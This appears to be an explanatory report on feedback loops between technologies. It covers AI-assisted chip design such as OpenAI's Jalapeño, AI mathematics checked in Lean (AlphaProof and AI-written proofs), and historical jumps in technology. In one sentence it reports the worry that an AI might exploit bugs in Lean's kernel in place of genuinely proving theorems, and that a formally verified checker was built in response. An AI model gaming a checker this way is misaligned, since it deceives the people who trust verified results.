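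Checking a chip design is a bigger obstacle than writing it. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* estimates that *verification*, checking that the logic is correct, often takes more than half the design schedule. A mistake found after manufacturing can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* describes the economics as "generate cheap, reject expensive". An agent that produces ten times as many candidate designs gives engineers ten times as much to check, and progress depends on how quickly they can reject the bad ones.

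*Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026) adds that many faults come from unusual combinations of ordinary conditions. Ten settings with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and realistic simulations are slow. Li, who works for the start-up Nova Silicon, predicts that autonomous AI will make design tens to hundreds of times faster, but reports no results.

Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, reports that design problems that once took weeks to fix now often take days. Chen, a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, expects many projects to shrink to between six and nine months. This is a first-hand impression. Chen gives no measurements and does not credit AI alone for the speedup.

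Investors are betting on further progress. According to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, chip design costs the industry more than $80 billion a year in labour. Ricursive, a company founded by the team behind AlphaChip, has reached a valuation of $4 billion. The main barrier, according to the overview, is a lack of good training data, because most real chip designs are company secrets. OpenAI is working with Synopsys on a model specifically for chip design.

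### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most prominent finished chip designed with help from language models is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom to run its models. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to *tape-out*, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. A comparable chip normally takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

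The nine-month figure for OpenAI's chip depends on the starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the design time at about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* suggests that OpenAI may have counted only from when the logic code was final, which is plausible but a guess. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut the typical development time in half. Sixteen months is consistent with that if the typical time is close to three years.

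AI explains only part of the speed. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers, and the experience of Broadcom, which had already built custom chips for Google and others and could reuse many tested components. Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, went from the start of design to working in data centres in 15 months, long before language models could help. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear whether the companies used AI extensively.

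OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more specific account in an interview quoted in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*. Engineers gave the models components that people had already optimized, and the models found ways to make them smaller. This saved weeks. Brockman did not think any of the improvements were beyond human designers. One was already about twentieth on an engineer's list, and the engineer would have needed at least another month to reach it. If AI saved even two months, that would be a quarter of the eight-month difference between 16 months and a more usual 24.

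OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix multipliers by 10 per cent and of another type of arithmetic unit by 8 per cent. These self-reported figures are among the few on a language model's effect on a finished chip. In tests with several open models, Jalapeño processed more text per unit of energy than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched some of these tests in the lab, but they consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison. Jalapeño also uses newer memory than Blackwell, so its lead can't be attributed to AI.

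AI may have helped most after the chip was built. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote kernels for models that Jalapeño had never run, without help from the company's kernel engineers. At some settings, throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks. New chips often lose out to Nvidia's because they lack good software, so AI's help with software could matter more than a slightly smaller circuit.

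### From idea to working data centre

AI developers can't benefit from a chip until a factory has made it in large numbers and someone has installed it. The table lists the stages and the evidence that AI has shortened them. Some of the times come from Jalapeño, whose dates are unusually well documented.

| Stage | Time | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture | Part of a design phase of 18 to 36 months | No measured effect |
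| Writing the logic code | Part of the same phase | Probably somewhat; no reliable figure |
| Verification | Often more than half of the design phase | Somewhat; Renesas reports 30% higher productivity |
| Layout | Weeks to months | Yes, by weeks for Jalapeño |
| Making the first samples | About 6 months (Jalapeño) | Hardly; GPUs speed up mask correction |
| Testing and first software | About 3 months (Jalapeño) | Probably, through AI-written kernels |
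| Reaching volume production | About 16 months more (Jalapeño, planned) | No sign of it |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years, alongside the other stages | No sign of it |
| Building a new chip factory, if needed | Several years | No sign of it |

OpenAI plans to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. Google's Trillium took a similar time, from tape-out in October 2022 to general availability for cloud customers in December 2024.

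Suppose an ordinary chip takes 24 months to design and another 25 to reach volume production. Halving the design time would shorten this 49-month cycle by 12 months, or 24 per cent. For Jalapeño, with 16 months of design, the cycle is 41 months, and halving the design time would shorten it by only 20 per cent. Even if design took no time, manufacturing, testing and expansion would still take 25 months.

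The saving is smaller still if verification doesn't speed up. If verification takes 12 of the 24 months and AI halves only the other 12, the whole cycle shrinks from 49 months to 43, or by 12 per cent. Chen expects limits on manufacturing capacity to show up sooner as design gets faster.

Companies don't wait for one chip to reach volume production before starting the next, so a shorter cycle wouldn't necessarily bring new generations more often, but it would make each generation less out of date. An architect can make better choices when predicting what AI models will need in three years rather than four. Even so, if better AI leads to a better chip design today, most of the resulting computing power arrives two or more years later.

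### The strong and weak links

Demand for AI is now the strongest link from AI to chips. OpenAI describes a cycle in which better chips make better models, which bring in more revenue, which pays for the next generation of chips. A similar economic feedback loop once connected PCs and processors, but spending on AI chips has been growing by around 68 per cent a year.

Higher sales lead to proportionally smaller increases in research. Nvidia's annual reports show that its revenue rose from $27.0 billion in the 2023 financial year to $130.5 billion in 2025, while its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. Research spending therefore rose by about 0.36 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in revenue. Nvidia spent most of the extra revenue in those two years on producing more chips or kept it as profit. Its research spending may catch up later, though, and its suppliers and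 competitors also do research.

The technological link looks much weaker. If the two types of circuit that AI shrank in Jalapeño filled half of the chip, the chip's total area would fall by about 4.5 per cent. At the current rate of improvement in price-performance, that is worth roughly six weeks of progress. If AI provided a gain of this size in every generation, and generations came two years apart, AI would account for about 6 per cent of the improvement in price-performance. The true figure could be lower, because memory and packaging also cost money, or higher, because the estimate leaves out time saved and better software.

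A similar calculation gives a rough elasticity. The computing power used to train the leading models grows about 25-fold in two years. If that growth improved chips by 4.7 per cent, equivalent to shrinking them by 4.5 per cent, then a 1 per cent increase in training computation improved chips by about 0.014 per cent. This is close to the 0.02 estimated for cheap steam power and metal goods in 1800. Even if each generation's gain were ten times as large, the elasticity would be only about 0.12. The loop would still be far from sustaining its own acceleration, even if its other links passed on every improvement in full.

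This estimate describes the recent past and rests on one company's figures for one chip. The link could strengthen quickly if agents became good at verification or began to find better architectures, as human designers did with the TPU. A chipmaker would have to design the same chip with and without AI to measure the link properly, and none has published such a comparison.

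## AI mathematics and proof-checking software

Better AI takes two years or more to lead to better chips, but software that checks mathematical proofs can respond to AI within hours. AI models can learn from the checker's results, and the proofs they write can make later proofs easier to write and check. Both links of this coupled loop exist, but most of AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 seems to have come from models that reason in ordinary language.

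### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, but nobody can read every result their own work relies on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". A *proof assistant* is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, the most popular proof assistant, at Microsoft in 2013. It was originally meant to prove that computer programs were correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

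A Lean user builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals. Lean turns the tactics into a fully detailed proof, which a small program called the *kernel* checks. Users can use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so they don't have to start from the axioms each time.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its user had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty statement as meaningful, although it would reject any attempt to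 prove it. Someone therefore has to read each theorem's statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

Language models can write convincing proofs that contain mistakes, and human experts are too slow to grade millions of attempts. The proof-checking program Lean can grade them automatically. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train a system called AlphaProof.

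The team first trained a neural network on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. AlphaProof thus learned the basics of Lean from human-written proofs.

AlphaProof then needed problems to practise on. Few existed in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but this mattered little because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

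For each attempt, the network takes the current goal as input, suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program explores the most promising tactics, much as a chess program explores promising moves. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search has to prove every part. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, and the next search uses the improved network. The main training used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's TPU chips provide in 20 days. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof repeats this cycle on variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions.

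At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another Google system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

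AlphaProof solved more problems when given more computing, but with steeply diminishing returns. It solved 33.2 per cent of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes on one TPU per problem. It solved 58.3 per cent with an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

Gaps in Mathlib also limited AlphaProof. The library lacked material for olympiad geometry, so a separate system handled the geometry problem. To fill other gaps, the project added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics, many of which later became part of Mathlib. AI research therefore improved the library, although people rather than AlphaProof probably wrote the additions.

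A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, moved on to unsolved problems. According to Engineer News (2026), it solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

### What AI has added to the library

Mathlib reached 2 million lines of code on 28 October 2025, after roughly eight years of work (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*). By July 2026 it had 2.3 million, according to Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Between those dates it grew at a rate of about 400,000 lines a year, up from an earlier average of 250,000.

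There is no published figure for AI's share of Mathlib, but it is probably small. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote in February that most of the library's maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write it. Buzzard expected AI-written proofs to be about ten times as long as necessary. Reviewers have to approve every addition, and thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a queue of contributions that is growing partly because of AI tools. One proposal would send AI-written theorems to a separate library, where they would only have to be true.

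Outside Mathlib, AI has already written much more Lean code than people have. Three projects from 2026 show the scale.

| Month | Theorem | Lines of Lean | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős | 1.2 million | 3 weeks |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Months |

Together these projects are more than 13 times as long as Mathlib. Even if their proofs are ten times as long as necessary, they contain more mathematics than Mathlib, unless the projects overlap a lot.

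The feedback loop depends partly on whether later proofs build on this code. The Riemann proof imported none of the earlier AI-written libraries. Its only direct dependency is Mathlib, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The start-up Axiom built on AI-written code in its Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the important ones.

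Translating known proofs into Lean has become much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and 30 hours in November. The November translation was almost nine times as fast, although some of the gain could come from running more AI agents at once. Checking such long proofs still requires powerful computers. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the September version, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

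AI has also led to better checkers. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts asking Claude in late July to help build a checker that would justify each of its own steps. Breitner abandoned that design because it was too slow, but a by-product of the work led to con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. In November, less than four months after Breitner's request, the Lean community used con-leche to check the AI-written Riemann proof.

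### The pace in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025 the best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 97.6 per cent by September 2026.

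OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25 per cent of the others, so access does not seem to have inflated that model's score.

Progress on open problems was just as fast. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single new AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

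On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it had tried about 4,000 problems. They estimate that each result took an average of three hours of computing time and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. The hypothesis tightly limits the error in a known estimate of how many primes there are up to any given number. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day.

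### How far the forecasts missed

Most forecasters expected these results much later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues, asked its 339 experts when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50 per cent in about 2037.

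Prediction markets were closer. Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* shows a Manifold market as it stood in July 2025, with a 31 per cent chance for 2025 to 2029 and 33 per cent for the next five years, which puts the median in late 2032. Two other markets concerned FrontierMath. Mantic's *In what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* gives an expected date of March 2032, and Mantic's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* shows 2026 as the most likely year.

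| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problem | Expert panel | About 2037 | September 2026 | 11 years |
| Millennium Prize Problem | Manifold | Late 2032 | September 2026 | 6 years |
| 95% on FrontierMath | Manifold | March 2032 | September 2026 (Tier 4) | 5½ years |
| 80% on FrontierMath | Manifold | 2026 | By September 2026 (Tier 4) | None |

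The FrontierMath comparison is approximate, because the market questions were about the benchmark as a whole. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least even odds of a Millennium solution by 2030. One early success does not prove that the panel's probabilities were wrong, since an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens, but two such solutions within three months make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

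Stricter questions are harder to score. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may never count, because Alpöge guided the work.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone who puts AI's chance below 25 per cent. By February 2026, seven months before the Navier–Stokes result, Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

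### Did proof checking cause the speed?

The rise in FrontierMath scores did not require Lean. Models are scored on their final answers, which a simple program can check, and Epoch AI let them search the web and run code.

OpenAI's October results also relied mainly on ordinary language. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them, and Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Of the 290 theorems that came with any Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished translating some of the proofs. If so, Lean was mostly checking results that the model had already found. Such checking was still useful, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

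A smaller result from July shows how the work can be divided. OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck with a counterexample, in a 12-page document. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later Anthropic's model Fable had written one, and Buzzard checked it in less than five minutes. Lean did not help find the counterexample, but it may have saved experts days of reading.

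The Riemann proof depended much more on Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. No one could have checked that many pages by reading them. With Lean, dozens of people compiled the code, several independent checkers accepted it, and the community certified the proof within a day.

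Lean's role in discovering the proof is less clear. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first steered the search through an easier setting, then towards one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Lean could not supply such ideas, but it may have stopped errors from building up over months of work.

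Feedback from Lean may also have helped train the general-purpose models behind these results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems improve themselves most where feedback is most reliable, with formal proof checkers ranked highest. This supports the idea that proof checkers help AI improve, but it does not show how much Lean contributed to the leading models. As the survey notes, outsiders know only what AI companies choose to publish. Many mathematics problems also have numerical answers, which can provide a reliable training reward without a proof assistant.

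The simplest explanation for the timing is that better general-purpose models improved AI's skill at both ordinary-language mathematics and translation into Lean. As late as May 2026, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks into Lean was full of errors. AI became good at such translations that summer, shortly before the big ordinary-language results. Sol, for example, found the Grothendieck counterexample and also wrote the 1.2 million lines of Lean for the Erdős one. If the growing library had driven the discoveries, large AI-written libraries should have appeared first, and the new proofs should have relied on them.

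AI can also check written proofs without a complete translation into Lean. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

### Why a turn can take hours

A model can send a proof to Lean, read the error messages and try again without making anything physical. A failed attempt uses only computing time, whereas a faulty chip can cause months of delay. Once Lean accepts a theorem, any model can use it immediately. If each cycle took four hours, as with the Grothendieck counterexample, the loop could run more than 4,000 times in the 25 months that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is expected to take from finished design to large-scale production.

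Most of those turns of the loop would improve only the proof being worked on. To improve the AI, developers have to train it on the accepted proofs. This training took AlphaProof days for a single problem and about three weeks of computing for its general skills. Additions to Mathlib also have to wait for human reviewers. A short lag does not raise the loop strength, so even thousands of quick turns may not sustain acceleration.

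People remain a bottleneck even when software checks the proofs. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the necessary definitions. A person has to check that those lines mean what mathematicians intend.

Applying the results takes even longer. Lean can verify a 17-million-line proof in a day, but this doesn't show mathematicians why the theorem is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical applications for OpenAI's October results, but expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

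## Whether the loops caused sudden jumps

Two of the five pairs of technologies made a clear jump, one in the fuel efficiency of steam engines in the 1770s and the other in the cost of DNA sequencing in 2008. New inventions explain most of the gain in both cases. Computers and chips improved each other for decades, and their progress was the steadiest of the five pairs.

| Pair | Strength in each direction | Lag | Main bottleneck | Outcome |
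|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and metalworking | Metalworking to steam: strong. Steam to metalworking: weak until about 1840 | 2 to 70 years | Slow adoption of steam outside mining | Jump of about 16 years, then slower growth |
| Computers and chips | Strong both ways | About 4 years | Manufacturing | Steady trend, later a slowdown |
| Computing and DNA sequencing | Computing to sequencing: strong. Sequencing to computing: almost none | No full turn | Data analysis | Jump of 6 to 14 years |
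| AI and AI chips | Chips to AI: strong. AI to chips: strong through sales, weak through design | 2 years or more | Manufacturing and data centres | Steady trend, driven mainly by spending |
| AI mathematics and proof checkers | AI to proof software: strong. Proof checkers to AI: useful, size unknown | Hours for a proof, weeks for training | People who check what a theorem states | Probably a change of pace |

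These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of the links. Most of the jump in steam engines came from Watt's separate condenser, which did not depend on better metalworking. The jump in sequencing came from new chemistry and imaging, and there was no return link from sequencing that could have closed a loop. Computers and chips had strong links in both directions, but diminishing returns offset them. The link from AI to chips through sales is strong because AI companies buy so many chips, but AI's measured effect on chip design is tiny.

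The conclusion about AI mathematics is the least certain, because the FrontierMath benchmark was too new to have an earlier trend for comparison and proof checkers may have contributed little to the rise in scores.

Coupled loops are unlikely to cause jumps because they usually need many turns to make a large difference. Suppose someone measures a technology once a year, and a loop raises its growth rate by a quarter with each turn. To produce a ten-year discontinuity, growth between two measurements would have to average 11 times the old rate. That would take about 17 turns in a year, or one every three weeks. The loop between computers and chips took about four years per turn. AlphaProof's main training took about three weeks, but there is no sign that each round of training makes progress a quarter faster.

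AI Impacts makes a similar point about AI that improves itself. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so this would not strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look like one if the steps came quickly enough. The group adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast or far enough to dominate.

### A survey of historical jumps

Five pairs are too few to show how often loops cause jumps. AI Impacts has examined many more technologies, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) summarizes the results. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

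AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity subtracts the years since the previous record, so a century's worth of progress after a century without any doesn't count as a discontinuity. Noisy or sparse data can produce a high value by chance, so a researcher also judged whether each record clearly broke with an established trend. AI Impacts (2019) calls the discontinuities that passed this test "robust".

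The survey found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused robust discontinuities of at least a hundred years, and 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one such discontinuity. On average, they accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

These percentages are weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They describe their selection as "heavily skewed" and treat the frequencies in it as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The data also contain errors, though Grace would be surprised if correcting them added more than three events to the current ten or removed more than three.

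The two AI trends in the survey were fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. That year, the Swedish association that produced the ratings began running some programs on a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also jumped on other lists that hadn't changed their hardware, so the faster computer and Rybka 3 both seem to have contributed.

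AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts its lead at three years for the raw error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal. The competition had run only twice before, so nobody can say which scale gives the right trend. AlexNet depended on gaming chips, but even this strong link from chips to AI did not produce a jump large enough to count in the survey.

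### Were loops behind the ten largest jumps?

AI Impacts did not record whether a coupled loop contributed to any of the ten events, so the last two columns of this table are this report's interpretation of the AI Impacts case studies.

| Event | Record | Years ahead | Likely main cause | Sign of a coupled loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 | Investment | None |
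| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Threshold | None |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Investment | None |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Threshold, new funding | None |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Investment | None |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Threshold | Possible |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory | None |
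| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physical effect, investment | None |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold, investment | Possible |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials | None |

Aircraft and rockets are the best candidates for a loop, since better engines and better airframes may have encouraged each other's development. The case studies don't measure this effect, so a weak loop could have gone unnoticed in these or other cases. But simpler causes are enough to explain all ten jumps.

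A new physical effect can suddenly make a technology far more powerful. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they released energy from atomic nuclei. The chain reaction inside a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop, but not one between two technologies.

A sudden investment can have a similar effect. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous known record was around one mile. The gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may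 have been possible for some time without being worth building.

One of the jumps helped with another, since the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. But Grace doubts that the ship was necessary, because other ships had laid the first.

Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for these features, and Grace gives an average of 0.7 for everything else. By contrast, shipping companies competed to have the fastest Atlantic liner, and the speed record rose in small steps. Economic feedback loops depend on improvements that customers pay for, such as cheaper computing. If the pattern holds, measures of those improvements are the least likely to jump. But the survey included only three measures of overall value, and Grace warns that jumps in them would have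 been hard to detect.

### How a threshold turns steady progress into a jump

A technology can improve steadily for years without affecting a record if it can't yet do the task. Once it can, those years of progress show up in the record all at once.

Transatlantic flight is an example. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing meant flying about 1,600 miles.

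Aircraft gained speed and range over the next 16 years. Bowen and Rodrigue describe how the First World War led to much better designs, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first non-stop Atlantic crossing. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that ships had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year.

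The aircraft's speed was not a jump by the standards of aviation. The survey's separate series for flight speed shows its first discontinuity of more than ten years in 1956. Atlantic crossing speeds jumped because aircraft had been getting faster gradually before they had enough range to cross the ocean.

For ballistic missiles, physics ties range to speed. They fly without power for most of their journey, so they have to be fast at the start to go far. If air resistance and the curvature of the Earth are left out, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of

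R = v² / g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, it has to start at about 5,000 metres per second. Its horizontal speed is then about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. For weapons crossing the Atlantic, the survey's last discontinuity before the missile was a 1945 aircraft that flew at 288 knots.

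The Soviet R-7 became the first successful intercontinental missile in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it probably averaged about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The exact speed hardly matters, because the jump would be less than 100 years only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

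Investment contributed here too. RussianSpaceWeb describes a large Soviet missile programme that began soon after the Second World War and built on German technology. But even with slower, cheaper development, the first missile to cross the ocean would have broken the record by a wide margin unless aircraft had improved as fast as rockets. Anyone tracking rocket speeds could have expected this.

A coupled loop would have changed the date of this jump more than its size. If engines and materials had improved each other faster, missiles would have reached intercontinental range sooner, but they would still have needed a speed of about 7,000 knots. The jump in flight could have varied more in size, because an aircraft's range does not determine its speed. A loop that improved speed but not range would have made that jump larger.

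A loop can also bring other technologies to their thresholds. The essay *Two Kinds of Technology Change* credits Moore's law with taking many ideas from unprofitable to ubiquitous in a decade or two. Steady progress in computers and chips could therefore still cause rapid changes in industries that used them.

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect fewer jumps in economic value than in technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay more, so value for money would rise much less than performance. Nuclear weapons are consistent with this, since they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives of the same total power. But the argument assumes that people can see the threshold coming, and by the time scientists understood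 that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Feedback loops are more likely to change the pace of progress than to cause a jump, but the two often happen together. Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a discontinuity, so at most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity had a sharp change of pace. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set a speed record 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956, for example, annual gains rose from 16 miles per hour to 129.

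This pattern could mean that a jump sometimes starts a feedback loop. The first version of a new technology attracts customers and researchers, who improve it and so attract more of both. But a new technology also has many easy improvements left, so progress can speed up without a loop. Grace made the count quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it.

Part of the overlap may come from the way the survey measured jumps. Suppose someone records a technology's progress every ten years, and the rate of progress triples just after one record. The next record will show thirty years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a 20-year discontinuity even though there was no jump. A feedback loop that changed the pace could therefore look like a sudden advance in sparse data.

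Steam engines and DNA sequencing don't fit the pattern very well, since progress in both later slowed. A discontinuity may be a reason to expect faster progress for a while, but it didn't start a lasting acceleration in either case.

Technologies can also advance in bursts without any loop. Sood and Tellis found that long pauses often separate large gains. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, hardly improved for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead after almost two decades. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposes a forecasting model called Step And Wait for this kind of progress.

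### Sempere's count of fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias in AI Impacts' survey. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not selected them for sudden jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not.

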